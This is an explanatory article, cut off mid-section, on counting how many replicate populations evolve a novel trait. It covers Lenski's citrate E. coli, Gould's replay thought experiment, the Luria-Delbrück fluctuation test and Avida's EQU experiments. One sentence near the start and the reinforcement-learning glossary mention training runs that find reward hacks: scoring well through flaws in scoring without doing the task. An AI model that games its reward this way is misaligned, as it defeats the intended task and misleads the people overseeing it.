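# Replicate populations in digital evolution and microbial experiments as models of rare innovation

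## Why count how many populations evolve a new trait

In experimental evolution, researchers set up populations under controlled conditions and watch them evolve. The populations are usually microbes, which reproduce quickly and take up little room, but they can also be computer programs that copy themselves, mutate and compete. Researchers often start several populations, called replicates, from one ancestor and keep them under the same conditions, so any differences that build up between replicates come from chance events. The replicates mostly change in similar ways, but occasionally only some of them evolve a novelty, a qualitatively new trait that the ancestor did not show.

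Two counts of populations that evolved a new trait are especially well known. In an experiment on the digital evolution platform Avida, 23 of 50 populations evolved the hardest logic function that was rewarded. In Richard Lenski's long-term experiment with the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, one of 12 populations evolved the ability to grow on citrate when oxygen was present.

A trait that appears in only one of several replicate populations may be a rare accident, or that population may have become more likely to produce it. *The Evolution of a Key Innovation in an Experimental Population* (Blount, 2011) framed the citrate case as a choice between these two hypotheses. The trait might have needed an extremely rare mutation that could have occurred in any of the 12 populations at any time, or it might have needed earlier mutations that had already accumulated in that one population. Biologists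 use the term potentiation for an earlier change that raises the chance of a novelty without producing it. If the population was potentiated, a sample taken from it shortly before the trait appeared should be more likely than the original ancestor to evolve the trait on a second try, whereas the two should be equally likely to do so if the mutation was merely rare.

Machine-learning researchers meet the same puzzle when some training runs, and not others, come upon a way to score well without doing the task.

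### How a new trait arises and spreads

*Contingency and determinism in evolution* (Blount, Lenski and Losos, 2018) explains evolution through four processes. Mutation, which changes an organism's genetic material, and recombination, which brings together genes from different individuals, create genetic variation. Natural selection and genetic drift determine what happens to that variation. Selection is systematic because variants that survive and reproduce better than others in a given environment tend to become more common. Drift is the change in variants' frequencies that comes from luck in which individuals survive and reproduce.

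Drift matters even in very large populations, because every new mutation begins in one individual. A bacterium with a useful mutation can die, or fail to make it into the next flask, before it leaves many descendants. In a textbook approximation, a mutation that raises fitness by 1% has only about a 2% chance of escaping this early loss.

Most of the microbes in these experiments reproduce asexually, so a mutation stays within the lineage where it arose. If one cell acquires useful mutation A and another acquires useful mutation B, their descendants cannot combine the two. The lineages compete instead, and the one with the bigger advantage may drive the other extinct. This process, called clonal interference, complicates counting the populations that evolve a trait, because a population that lacks the trait at the end of an experiment may have produced it several times and lost it each time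 to a faster-growing competitor. Leon, D'Alton and colleagues (2018), in *Innovation in an E. coli evolution experiment*, argue that the citrate innovation depended on the population keeping its potential to adapt until competition subsided.

Mutations also alter one another's effects, an interaction known as epistasis. Suppose that mutation B is useless on its own but helpful in a cell that already carries A. A population in which A has spread, perhaps for reasons unrelated to B, can now benefit from B, while replicate populations without A cannot. *Historical Contingency Causes Divergence in Adaptive Expression of the lac Operon* explains that if the effects of mutations on fitness were wholly independent, later changes would not depend causally on earlier ones. Epistasis creates that dependence, and the result is historical contingency, meaning that what a lineage can evolve depends on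 which chance events happened to it before.

Biologists often picture evolution as movement across a landscape in which position stands for genotype and height for fitness. Selection pushes a population uphill, while mutation and drift scatter it. If the landscape has a single smooth peak, every replicate should eventually reach it. On a rugged landscape, replicates that took different first steps may climb different peaks, and some may get stuck on a low one. Blount and colleagues point out that using this picture as an explanation is circular, because most of what biologists know about the shape of such landscapes comes from the experiments whose outcomes they want to explain.

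### Replaying life's tape

The best-known form of the question comes from the palaeontologist Stephen Jay Gould, in *Wonderful Life* (1989), a book about the Burgess Shale, a fossil bed in British Columbia some 530 million years old. By Gould's account, the Burgess animals had a wider range of basic body plans than all the animals in today's seas, and most of those plans died out. Gould wanted to know whether the survivors lasted because they were better built. Suppose that ten designs out of a hundred survive. If better anatomy decides which ones, the same ten will survive every time history is rerun, but if luck decides, each run would yield a different ten, out of more than 17 trillion possible sets.

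Gould proposed a thought experiment in which we rewind the tape of life to some point in the past, erase everything that happened afterwards, and let it run again. He expected every replay to take a radically different course. Each step would still have its causes, and a historian could explain the outcome afterwards, but nobody could have predicted it at the start. "The bad news," he wrote, "is that we can't possibly perform the experiment."

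Simon Conway Morris, a palaeontologist who had worked on the Burgess fossils, drew the opposite lesson from the history of life. Conway Morris (2010), in *Evolution*, bases his case on convergence, the independent evolution of similar features in separate lineages. Flight evolved at least twice, and possibly four times, among the theropod dinosaurs. Some bacteria build protein compartments strikingly like the coats of viruses, with no common origin. If unrelated lineages keep evolving the same solutions, he argues, few solutions must work, and a replayed tape would produce similar results even if evolution took a different route. On this view, the citrate result is a real case of contingency "but of only parochial relevance", since most other microbes can already use citrate.

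Examples of convergence don't show how repeatable evolution is, because they count only the lineages that evolved a trait. Blount and colleagues give the example of sabre teeth, which evolved at least three times among the Carnivora and once each in two other groups of mammals. Nobody knows how many other lineages faced similar conditions and never evolved sabre teeth, so these five cases could be five out of six or five out of five hundred. Gould's argument for contingency has the same weakness, because a list of one-offs (elephants, chameleons, the platypus) doesn't show how many lineages had the opportunity to become something similar.

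Part of the dispute also comes from the word "contingency", which has two nearly opposite uses, as Zion, Katz and Hershberg (2024) note in *Escherichia coli adaptation under prolonged resource exhaustion is characterized by extreme parallelism*. It can mean an unlikely event that nobody could foresee, or an event that depends on an earlier one and is quite likely once that one has happened. Their experiment shows why the distinction matters. They founded five populations of *E. coli* in July 2015, gave them no fresh food afterwards, and sequenced 637 clones over the first six years. Evolution was highly repeatable. Excluding clones with abnormally high mutation rates, about 88% of mutations fell in less than 6% of the genome, in stretches that had mutated in at least two of the populations. About a third of the repeatedly mutated sites were also statistically associated with mutations at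 another site, as one would expect if one mutation made another more likely. These associations do not prove cause, but they are consistent with evolution that is repeatable and also depends on earlier mutations.

### Bringing the replay into the laboratory

Microbes made a modest version of Gould's experiment possible, largely because they survive freezing. Lenski founded the 12 *E. coli* populations from a single clone in 1988, and the laboratory has moved each of them into fresh medium every day since. Every 500 generations, it also freezes a sample of each population, so researchers can later revive earlier generations.

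Blount and colleagues distinguish three experimental designs. In a parallel replay experiment, identical populations evolve side by side under identical conditions. In an analytic replay experiment, usually just called a replay experiment, researchers restart evolution many times from samples saved at different points and record how often an outcome recurs. In a historical difference experiment, they let populations diverge, move them all to a new environment, and follow what happens to their differences. Of the 51 studies Blount and colleagues surveyed, 35 used the parallel design, 14 used some form of the historical difference design, and only five restarted populations from saved samples.

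In 1995, Michael Travisano and colleagues published the first historical difference experiment to quantify the effect of history. They took one clone from each of the 12 populations after 2,000 generations on glucose, founded three new populations from each clone, and let these 36 populations evolve for 1,000 generations on a different sugar, maltose. Differences among the three populations from the same clone can only reflect chance during the maltose phase. Differences between populations from different clones, beyond what chance would produce, reflect what happened during the glucose phase. An improvement common to all 36 reflects adaptation to maltose.

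The founding clones varied greatly in how well they grew on maltose, because adapting to glucose had changed each of them differently. After 1,000 generations, most of that variation in fitness had gone. Selection had largely removed the effect of history on fitness, much as Conway Morris would expect. Later experiments of this type often found the same convergence in fitness, with traces of history left in the genes, but in some the differences in fitness never fully disappeared. Smith, Smith and colleagues, in *Fitness of evolving bacterial populations is contingent on deep and shallow history*, report that both remote ancestry and recent adaptation affected how fit their bacteria became, but only recent adaptation had a predictable effect.

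Every population has some degree of fitness, which selection can raise in many small steps, whereas a new trait such as growth on citrate is either present or absent. Convergence in fitness is therefore weak evidence about how repeatably a new trait will evolve. The natural way to measure that is to count the populations that evolve the trait.

### What "1 of 12" can establish

If *k* of *n* replicate populations evolve the trait, the share *k*/*n* estimates *p*, the chance that a population started in the same way will evolve it before the experiment ends. With few replicates this estimate is rough, and a 95% confidence interval indicates how rough. The usual "exact" method sets the interval's lower end at the value of *p* for which *k* or more populations would evolve the trait 2.5% of the time, and its upper end at the value for which *k* or fewer would do so 2.5% of the time.

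For one success in 12, the lower end solves

1 − (1 − *p*)¹² = 0.025,

which gives *p* ≈ 0.002. The upper end solves

(1 − *p*)¹² + 12*p*(1 − *p*)¹¹ = 0.025,

where the left-hand side is the chance of no successes plus the chance of exactly one. This gives *p* ≈ 0.38. The count of 1 in 12 is thus compatible with a trait that would appear in one population out of 500 and with a trait that would appear in more than one out of three. For 23 of 50 the same method gives 32% to 61%. Another common method, the Wilson interval, gives 33% to 60% for the larger experiment and 1.5% to 35% for the smaller one. The choice of method hardly matters at 50 replicates, but at 12 it moves the lower end sevenfold, which is a fair warning against leaning on that number.

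A count of zero still limits how large *p*, the probability that a population evolves the trait, is likely to be. If none of *n* populations evolves the trait, the largest plausible *p* is the value at which a count of zero would occur 5% of the time, so (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. For small *p*, the solution is close to 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. This approximation is called the rule of three. Zero out of 50 puts *p* below about 6%, while zero out of 12 only puts it below about 25% by the rule, or 22% by the full equation. The rule also gives the number of populations needed to detect a rare trait. If a trait appears in 1% of populations, an experiment needs about 300 populations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once.

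Each of these figures is the fraction of populations that evolved the trait before the experiment ended. A population without the trait at that point may still evolve it later, and statisticians call its waiting time censored. The citrate trait appeared after more than 31,000 generations, so if Lenski's group had stopped at 30,000, the count would have been zero of 12. *Replaying the tape of life in the twenty-first century* similarly notes that populations that converge on a nearby fitness peak over a short run may not reach the highest peak over a longer one.

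How much the count would rise in a longer experiment depends on how the trait arises. If each population has a constant chance λ per generation of evolving it, the share that has done so by generation *T* is 1 − e^(−λ*T*). An experiment with 23 successes out of 50 would then be expected to reach about 35 if it ran twice as long, and one with a single success out of 12 would reach about two. If the trait needs two rare steps in order, the share at first grows with the square of time, so doubling the run at that stage roughly quadruples the count. In principle, the dates at which populations acquire a trait can therefore help show how it arose, but a single date is very weak evidence. Blount and colleagues still reported only one citrate user out of 12 after more than 65,000 generations. If the chance were constant and as large as the first success suggests, a second wait as long as the first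 would pass without another success more than a third of the time.

A more basic reason the count cannot settle Blount's question is that identical replicates start with the same *p* whether the trait takes one very rare mutation or a chain of more common ones. Their chances may diverge during the experiment, until one population is very likely to evolve the trait and the rest have no chance, but the final count is the same whether or not this happens. To distinguish the two explanations, researchers have to measure the odds again partway through.

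### Jackpots in parallel cultures

Bacteriologists faced a similar problem in the 1940s, and the solution is still the basic tool for measuring rare mutations. When a virus attacks a culture of bacteria, the liquid clears as the cells die. Hours or days later it often turns cloudy again, because a few resistant bacteria have survived and multiplied. Some researchers thought that contact with the virus induced the resistance, while others thought that the resistant cells were mutants already present in the culture. Testing the survivors could not show which view was right, since their offspring would be resistant either way.

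Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, first tried to measure how the proportion of resistant cells changed as a culture grew, but the results varied from day to day and they could not reproduce them. They eventually realised that this variation was itself evidence of how resistance arose.

Luria and Delbrück grew many separate cultures, each from a few sensitive cells, and then spread each one on a plate covered with virus. If contact with the virus causes resistance, every cell has the same small chance of surviving at that moment, and the number of survivors per culture should follow a Poisson distribution, the pattern of rare independent events, in which the variance equals the mean. If resistance comes from mutations during growth, the number of survivors depends on when the mutations happen. A mutation in the last generation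 leaves one or two resistant cells, while one ten generations earlier leaves about a thousand. Early mutations are rare because the culture is still small, but each one produces many resistant descendants. Most cultures should therefore contain few resistant cells or none, and an occasional "jackpot" culture, which Luria and Delbrück compared to a slot machine payout, should contain a great many.

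As a control, Luria and Delbrück took repeated samples from a single culture. In one such test, ten samples averaged 16.7 resistant colonies with a variance of 15, as random sampling predicts. Counts from separate cultures varied far more. In the experiment with 87 cultures, 29 had no resistant bacteria, 17 had exactly one, and four had more than 200 each. The mean was 28.6 and the variance 6,431. The survivors occurred in groups of related cells, and each group must have descended from a resistant cell that lived before the virus was added.

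The same cultures also yield a mutation rate. Mutation events, as opposed to mutant cells, should follow the Poisson pattern, and if a culture experiences *m* of them on average, the share of cultures with none is

P₀ = e^(−*m*).

Taking logarithms gives *m* = −ln(P₀). Dividing by *N*, the final number of cells per culture, gives the estimate that biologists still use:

rate = −ln(P₀)/*N*.

In the 87-culture experiment, 29 cultures had no resistant cells, so P₀ was one third and *m*, the mean number of mutations per culture, was −ln(1/3), or 1.10. With 2.4 × 10⁸ cells per culture, Luria and Delbrück put the rate at about 3 mutations per billion cell divisions. The logarithm is needed because a culture with resistant cells may have had more than one mutation, and counting such cultures would miss the extra mutations.

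This method ignores how many mutants each culture contains, which protects it from jackpots. A second estimate from the same experiment, based on the average number of resistant cells, was about five times higher, which Luria and Delbrück attributed to an excess of early mutations. But the method also discards most of the data, and it fails if nearly all the cultures have mutants or nearly none do. Modern versions of this fluctuation test often fit the whole distribution of mutant counts instead. *Fast evolution of SOS-independent multi-drug resistance in bacteria* estimated the rate this way, using 96 parallel cultures for each condition.

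The formula assumes that every cell has the same fixed chance of mutating, but potentiation is a change in that chance or in what the mutation can do. Researchers can still run the test separately on the ancestor and on a clone from a later generation, then compare the rates. Blount measured rates of mutation to citrate use for this purpose, alongside the replays from frozen samples.

### Terms from reinforcement learning

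Reinforcement learning trains a computer model by trial and error. The model's policy sets the probability of each action in each situation. A scoring procedure gives each attempt a number, the reward, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring actions more probable. A number called the seed fixes a run's random choices, so runs that differ only in their seeds can serve as replicates. A checkpoint is a copy of the model saved partway through training. Researchers can restart a run from it, much as microbiologists revive a frozen sample. An exploit, or reward hack, is a behaviour that earns reward through a flaw in the scoring rather than by doing the intended task.

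## Avida: 23 of 50 digital populations evolved the hardest logic function

Avida's digital organisms are self-copying programs that compete for space and processing time. Researchers set the rules of the environment but don't choose which copying errors occur or which programs survive. Lenski took up Avida alongside his work with bacteria, partly because the software records every mutation in every organism, so a researcher can trace a trait back to the ancestor through every generation.

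In 2003 Richard Lenski, the computer scientist Charles Ofria, the philosopher Robert Pennock and the physicist Christoph Adami used Avida to study an old problem in Darwin's theory. An organ such as the eye is too complicated to appear all at once, so it must have evolved through intermediate forms, most of which have died out. In their paper, *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, they chose a logic function called EQU, short for "equals", as their complex feature. They started 50 identical populations and counted how many evolved it.

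### How Avida works

Each organism's genome is a circular list of instructions, drawn from 26 kinds. A simulated processor carries them out in order unless one makes it jump elsewhere. Most kinds do simple jobs, such as moving a number from one register (a storage slot) to another, reading an input, or copying an instruction into the offspring's memory. Three are "no-operation" instructions, which do nothing alone but can modify the instruction before them. Only one of the 26, nand, is a logical operation.

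Every population began as 3,600 copies of a hand-written ancestor with 50 instructions. The ancestor needed 15 of them to copy itself efficiently. The other 35 were repeats of a single no-operation instruction, which mutation could turn into something useful. Each copied instruction had a 0.25% chance of mutating into a different one, and each copied genome had a 5% chance of gaining an instruction and a 5% chance of losing one. For the ancestor, this comes to an average of 0.225 mutations per offspring. Occasionally a genome divided unevenly, which duplicated or deleted a longer stretch of instructions.

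The population lived on a grid with room for 3,600 organisms. A newborn went into its parent's cell or one of the eight cells around it, and whatever occupied that cell died. Organisms that reproduced quickly therefore displaced slower ones. An organism could speed up by copying itself with fewer wasted steps, or by earning more processing time through logic functions. The two effects multiply:

fitness = replication efficiency × computational merit,

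where computational merit is the product of all the rewards the organism has earned. Avida also gave processing time in proportion to genome length, which offset the extra work of copying a longer genome.

Each run lasted 100,000 updates. In one update, the average organism carried out 30 instructions. The ancestor needed 189 instructions to produce an offspring, so a run lasted about 15,900 generations at the ancestor's pace. Populations in the same environment differed only in the random seed.

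### What NAND and EQU compute

Avida supplied the organisms with strings of 32 binary digits. To earn a reward, an organism had to read one or two strings and output the result of applying a logic function to them. NAND ("not and") compares two strings position by position and gives 0 where both have a 1, and 1 everywhere else. EQU gives 1 where the two strings agree and 0 where they differ. For example, given the shorter strings 0011 and 0101, NAND gives 1110 and EQU gives 1001.

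Every logic function of this kind can be built from NAND operations, and the smallest number needed, *n*, is a natural measure of difficulty. The team set the reward for each function at 2ⁿ, so the reward doubles with each extra operation.

| Function | Output for X = 0011, Y = 0101 | NAND operations needed | Processing time multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT (of X) | 1100 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | 1110 | 1 | 2 |
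| AND | 0001 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N (X or not Y) | 1011 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | 0111 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N (X and not Y) | 0010 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | 1000 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | 0110 | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | 1001 | 5 | 32 |

An organism could earn each reward only once in its life. The rewards multiplied together, so an organism that performed all nine functions would run its program about 34 million (2²⁵) times as fast as one of the same length that performed none.

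The paper's *Supplementary Information* (2003) contains a hand-written program for EQU, 19 instructions long, that uses the minimum of five NAND operations. With the same four-digit strings, it goes through these steps:

X NAND Y = 1110

Y NAND 1110 = 1011

X NAND 1110 = 1101

1011 NAND 1101 = 0110

0110 NAND 0110 = 1001

The remaining instructions fetch the inputs, keep the intermediate results in the right registers and output the answer. A program earned no reward for EQU if even one of the 32 digits in its answer was wrong. No single mutation to the ancestor could produce even the simplest functions.

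### One lineage, step by step

Of the 50 populations, 23 evolved EQU before the run ended. In one of the 23, Lenski and colleagues traced the most common final genotype back to the ancestor. Over the many thousands of generations in this lineage, an offspring differed from its parent 344 times, and the team counted each of these changes as one step.

The first gains came from faster copying. NAND appeared at step 17 and doubled the lineage's fitness. Three steps later a mutation destroyed NAND but produced OR_N, whose reward is twice as large, so fitness doubled again. Mutations that replaced one function with another were common. By step 109 the lineage could perform seven of the eight simpler functions. It had never performed the eighth, XOR, even though the hand-written program computes XOR on the way to EQU.

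At step 110, a mutation replaced a no-operation instruction with one that writes a position in memory into a register. This destroyed NAND and cut fitness to 49% of the parent's. Only two organisms ever had this genotype. Thirteen updates later, a mutation in a descendant replaced an input-output instruction with one that saves a number to a stack, which enabled the descendant to perform EQU but destroyed AND. Gaining EQU multiplied fitness by 32 and losing AND divided it by 4, so the descendant was eight times as fit as its parent. Over the two steps, fitness rose almost fourfold.

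The harmful mutation at step 110 might have survived only because something very valuable happened to arise in the same genome immediately afterwards, or EQU might have depended on it. Lenski and colleagues reversed the mutation in the first organism that performed EQU, and the organism lost the function. The mutation had halved fitness when it arose but was essential to EQU one step later, an example of epistasis.

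The reversal shows less than it may seem to, because undoing any of many other changes would also have destroyed EQU. The team replaced each instruction in the same organism's genome with a blank, one at a time, and found that 35 of the 60 were necessary for EQU. Of these, 27 had evolved since the ancestor, and all but one of the 27 were in place before the final mutation. Step 110 stands out because selection worked against it, whereas most of the other necessary instructions had arrived without harm or with some benefit. The reversal also doesn't show how much the mutation raised the chance of EQU, since the lineage might have found another way without it.

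The blanking experiment also gave evidence that EQU was built from existing parts. Of the 35 instructions essential to EQU, 22 were also necessary for simpler functions. After EQU appeared, the lineage went through another 233 steps before the end of the run. By step 306 it had recovered NAND and AND and added XOR, and it performed all nine functions from then on.

### What the 23 successes had in common

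The number of steps before EQU first appeared ranged from 51 in one population to 721 in another. In principle, 16 mutations would have been enough when combined with three instructions the ancestor already had, so even the lineage with the fewest steps took about three times as many as necessary.

Lenski and colleagues call the mutation that first produced EQU in each population "pivotal". Researchers studying the citrate trait call the same event "actualization". In 19 populations the pivotal step was a single mutation, and in four it was two mutations in one birth. Some of these mutations replaced an instruction, others inserted or deleted one, and one duplicated a short stretch of the genome. The replacements introduced ten different kinds of instruction. Different mutations could produce EQU, and whether one did depended on the genome it occurred in.

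The final programs also differed in how many instructions EQU needed, from 17 to 43 with a median of 28. The lowest count is two fewer than in the hand-written program, but the organism with that count had backup parts. The counts came from blanking one instruction at a time, which misses any part whose backup takes over, so they are minimums.

Of the 23 pivotal mutations that produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function, and 20 would have lowered fitness if EQU had carried no reward. Selection favoured all of them because EQU carried a reward of 32.

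The step immediately before the pivotal one was harmful in five of the 23 lineages, including the case study. When the team undid those five mutations, three lineages lost EQU, so its origin in those three had depended on the harmful mutation. This count covers only the last step before EQU, and it cannot show whether populations would have done worse without harmful mutations. Later Avida experiments tested that by preventing or reversing them.

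The parents of the first EQU performers could perform four to eight of the eight simpler functions, with a median of seven. Each simpler function was missing from at least one parent, so Lenski and colleagues concluded that no particular one was essential. Taken alone, this is weak evidence, because an earlier ancestor may have had the missing function and passed on useful instructions from it. In the case study, the parent lacked NAND only because that function had been lost one step before.

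### Changing the rewards

More generally, the genealogies can't show whether the simpler functions helped EQU evolve. Selection rewarded all nine functions in these populations, so a successful lineage would have picked up several simpler ones either way. To test whether they helped, the team had to remove their rewards.

They first removed the rewards for one or two simpler functions at a time. Leaving out one of the eight functions gives eight environments and leaving out two gives 28, and ten populations evolved in each of these 36 environments. EQU appeared at least once in every environment, and in 124 of the 360 populations. So no single simpler function or pair of them had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. This result is firmer than the one from the parents.

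The success rate was 34%, against 46% when all the functions earned rewards. Lenski and colleagues describe this as only slightly less, and the difference was not significant at the usual threshold (*P* = 0.076). But the original group had only 50 populations, so the comparison is imprecise. By a rough calculation, the data are compatible with anything from no difference to a fall of about 26 percentage points. An environment would also count as one in which EQU evolved if only one population in ten succeeded, so some functions may have helped a lot without being essential.

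In the most drastic treatment, 50 populations received a reward only for EQU, and none evolved it. If rewarding simpler functions made no difference, a split as lopsided as 23 to 0 would occur about four times in a billion.

This is the strongest causal evidence in the paper. The two groups had the same ancestor, mutation rates and number of updates, and apart from their random seeds they differed only in what the environment rewarded. Populations rewarded only for EQU had smaller genomes and faster generations, so they tried more genotypes, 21.5 million on average against 12.2 million, and lack of opportunity therefore doesn't explain the failures. Both numbers are tiny compared with the roughly 5.6 × 10⁷⁰ possible genomes of 50 instructions.

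Removing the rewards for simpler functions stopped selection from preserving those functions, but it also left the populations with shorter genomes. In the main experiment, genomes had tended to grow before EQU appeared, which may have given mutation and selection more instructions to act on. The treatment therefore shows that rewarding simpler functions mattered, but it cannot separate the effect of reusing their instructions from the effect of longer genomes. The 22 shared instructions in the case study are evidence that reuse accounted for at least part of the benefit. No treatment removed three to seven of the eight rewards, so the paper does not show how many a population could lose before EQU became very unlikely.

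A later experiment helps explain why the unrewarded populations failed. Nelson and Sanford (2011), in *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms*, ran Avida 20 times without rewarding any function. Seven of the nine functions still arose by mutation in most runs, but they stayed rare. NOT, the most common, peaked at an average of 97 organisms in a population of 3,600, while NOR peaked at about two. XOR and EQU never arose. Without rewards to preserve the simpler functions, a lineage that gained one usually died out or lost it before it could gain the next.

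### Did the experimenters stack the deck?

Lenski and colleagues expected some readers to object that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a feature that could be built from simpler, useful ones. They replied that this "is precisely what evolutionary theory requires", and pointed to the 50 populations that received no rewards for simpler functions, none of which evolved EQU.

The most persistent objectors came from the intelligent design movement, which holds that a designer explains some features of living things better than natural selection does. One of its main arguments, made by the biochemist Michael Behe, is that a system that stops working if any one part is removed could not have evolved step by step. Behe calls such systems irreducibly complex. The EQU programs seemed to be a counterexample, since removing any one of 35 instructions from the first of them destroyed the function.

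William Dembski, another leading figure in the movement, replied that the simulation "presupposes the very point at issue". Richard Hoppe quotes this argument at length in *Evolving Complex Stuff* (2004), an article on The Panda's Thumb, a blog that defends evolutionary theory. Dembski objected that Avida was built on the assumption that a complex system can be assembled from parts that are each useful on their own. He argued that a living system may contain some useful parts without being made up entirely of them. Winston Ewert made the same point ten years later. *Once again, desperately dissing Avida* (2014), also on The Panda's Thumb, quotes him asking whether realistic cases meet this requirement and complaining that "Avida has simply assumed an answer to that question."

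The objection has some force, because the environment rewarded most stages of a known solution. In the hand-written EQU program, the first NAND operation gives NAND, the second and third give the two forms of OR_N, and the fourth gives XOR, all of which are rewarded functions. Showing that evolution can reach a complex function through rewarded steps does not show that such steps led to the bacterial flagellum, Behe's favourite example.

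Lenski and colleagues were testing whether random mutation and selection could assemble a function that depends on dozens of interacting parts, given that simpler functions were useful. The outcome was not settled in advance, since 27 of the 50 populations did not evolve EQU in the time they had. This counts against the claim by Casey Luskin of the Discovery Institute, an organisation that promotes intelligent design, that EQU "was destined to evolve", as reported in The Panda's Thumb's *Desperately Dissing Avida* (2005). Pennock wrote in a letter to the magazine Discover that the team rewarded a function but did not specify how to code it. The results support this, as the successful populations found 23 different programs, and the case-study lineage reached EQU without ever having performed XOR, the last stage before EQU in the hand-written version.

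Ewert, Dembski and the engineer Robert Marks published their own analysis of Avida in 2009. In its abstract, which Dembski posted in *Deconstructing Avida* (2009), they call the graded rewards "stair step active information" and report that removing them makes Avida perform worse. Lenski's team had found the same thing with their 50 populations and had presented it as support for Darwin. The two sides agree on this result but disagree over whether the ancestors of living things had useful intermediate forms available to them. Experiments in Avida cannot settle that question, which requires biological evidence for each case.

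### How far the count depends on the settings

A separate criticism is that the rewards were large. Avida's default rewards multiply fitness by between 2 and 32. For comparison, Nelson and Sanford cite a mutation that spread through laboratory populations of *E. coli* with an advantage of about 1.4%. When they cut Avida's rewards to about 20%, only half the functions evolved. At 7.5% or less, no new functions evolved, and populations lost the ones they already had.

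In 2005, Hoppe had reported that lineages in informal runs with a flatter scale of rewards still evolved the most complex functions but took longer. Hoppe concluded that any net advantage would be enough. In Nelson and Sanford's runs, small advantages were not enough, at least at the mutation rate they used. Their organisms averaged 0.85 mutations per generation, nearly four times the rate for the ancestor in the 2003 experiment, so mutations constantly broke working functions and a small advantage could not make up for the losses.

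Other settings raise the count. With the default rewards and a 100-instruction ancestor, Nelson and Sanford found that an average of 8.6 of the nine functions spread to at least half the population. This implies that EQU did so in at least 17 of their 30 runs, and probably in more. Ofria reran the original experiment with a limited supply of the numbers that organisms process, so several kinds of organism could coexist instead of one taking over. Discover (2005) reports that every population then evolved EQU, in a fifth of the time. Ofria suspected that having several species gave evolution more chances to succeed. Ewert, Dembski and Marks found that Avida did worse when they replaced the ancestor's filler, one kind of no-operation instruction, with either of the other two kinds.

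The 46% rate therefore applies to one combination of ancestor, mutation rate, rewards and deadline, and is weak evidence of how often complex traits evolve in general. The comparison between environments depends less on the absolute rate, because both groups shared all the other settings.

### What the experiment leaves unexplained

Soon after the paper appeared, Nick Barton and Willem Zuidema wrote a commentary on it, *Evolution: The erratic path towards complexity* (2003). They found the experiment intriguing but thought that it made too little use of population genetics, the mathematical theory of how the frequencies of gene variants change. They were less surprised than Lenski's team by the harmful mutations. In a population of 3,600, some harmful mutations will spread by chance. Others survive because a beneficial mutation arises in the same genome, and asexual organisms cannot separate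 the two.

They also gave a rough formula for pairs like the one that produced EQU in the case study. Suppose that the first mutation arises at rate μ₁ and reduces fitness by a fraction *s*. Its descendants last for about 1/*s* generations before selection removes them. If a second mutation, arising at rate μ₂, turns up in that time and the combination is very beneficial, selection will pick up the pair. Successful pairs therefore arise at a rate of about

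μ₁μ₂/*s*,

compared with μ₁ for a single beneficial mutation.

The case study fits this well. The first mutation reduced fitness by 51%, so it should have lasted about two generations, and only two organisms ever carried it. The formula also shows why such pairs of mutations could arise during a run. A particular instruction replaces another at a particular site in about one copy out of 10,000. In a population of 3,600, a given single mutation should arise about every three generations, and a given pair whose first mutation is equally harmful about once in 14,000 generations, roughly the length of a run. This estimate assumes that the rest of the genome is ready for the pair throughout the run, which it isn't, but there may be many pairs that would work.

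Bacteria have mutation rates per site roughly ten million times lower than Avida's. Since the formula multiplies two such rates, even a population a hundred thousand times larger makes up for very little of the difference. Barton and Zuidema thought favourable pairs of this kind would be unlikely in most real organisms, although they mention examples, such as paired changes in RNA molecules where the second restores a fit that the first broke. The three origins of EQU that depended on a harmful step are a poor guide to how often evolution depends on such steps in nature.

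Barton and Zuidema's broader criticism was that the experiment came with no theory of its own result. Lenski and colleagues counted 23 populations that evolved EQU, but did not try to derive that number, or how long EQU took to evolve, from the mutation rates and rewards. Barton and Zuidema thought this should be possible, since the computer holds a complete fossil record. They also thought Avida could help biologists by giving them a fitness landscape to explore. Researchers can use population genetics to calculate what happens on a given landscape, but not to find out what the landscape looks like.

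The experiment also does not explain why 23 populations evolved EQU and the other 27 did not. The detailed genealogies all come from populations that succeeded, so they cannot show whether the others lacked some crucial early change or were just as likely to evolve EQU but ran out of time. Replaying evolution from saved stages of both kinds of population could distinguish between these explanations.

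## Later Avida experiments on stepping stones and replayed histories

In three of the 23 populations that evolved EQU in 2003, the function depended on a harmful mutation one step earlier. In *Digital Evolution*, a 2003 feature in PLoS Biology, Lenski described one way to measure how much such mutations matter. Avida calculates the fitness effect of each new mutation before it enters the population, then either allows or blocks it.

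### Blocking harmful mutations

Arthur Covert, Lenski, Claus Wilke and Ofria published a full study of this kind ten years later, *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* (2013). They disallowed harmful mutations in some populations and left others unrestricted as controls. The controls reached higher fitness, even though blocking harmful mutations ought to help a population in the short run. Some of the harmful mutations in the controls had served as stepping stones, combining with a later mutation to give an advantage that the population could not otherwise have reached.

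In the doctoral dissertation *An Empirical Analysis of Historical Contingency in Evolution*, Ferguson (2024) cites the same study's finding that a single harmful mutation raised the number of populations that evolved EQU from 13 of 20 to 20 of 20. If the mutation made no difference, the probability of a split at least this uneven would be about 0.008 by Fisher's exact test. The effect is therefore probably real, but 20 populations in each group are too few to measure its size well.

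The benefit came from a small minority of mutations. In a blog post about the work, Covert called these rescues extremely rare and wrote that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will lead to a benefit. They should be even rarer in bacteria, which mutate far less often.

Other researchers have blocked the stepping stones to phenotypic plasticity, the ability of one genotype to behave differently in different environments. According to the International Society for Artificial Life (ISAL), they killed any organism that evolved one of the intermediate steps they had identified, and the effect on plasticity showed that those steps had been important.

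### Adding parasites

Critics of the 2003 experiment had complained that its graded rewards meant the experimenters supplied the stepping stones themselves. *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (Zaman, Meyer and colleagues, 2014) removed the grading. An organism had to perform at least one of the nine logic functions to obtain resources, but a hard function earned no more than an easy one. Every population started from an organism that could perform only NOT.

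In half of the populations, they added parasites, which are also self-copying programs. A parasite could infect a host if the two shared at least one function, and it then took 80% of the host's processing time. A host could therefore escape by switching to a function that the parasites around it lacked.

EQU evolved in 17 of the 50 populations with parasites and in none of the 50 without them. Zaman and colleagues used Fisher's exact test and reported a *p*-value far below 0.001; the value calculated from these counts is about three in a million. Parasites died out before the end in 12 of the populations that had them, but the team still counted those populations.

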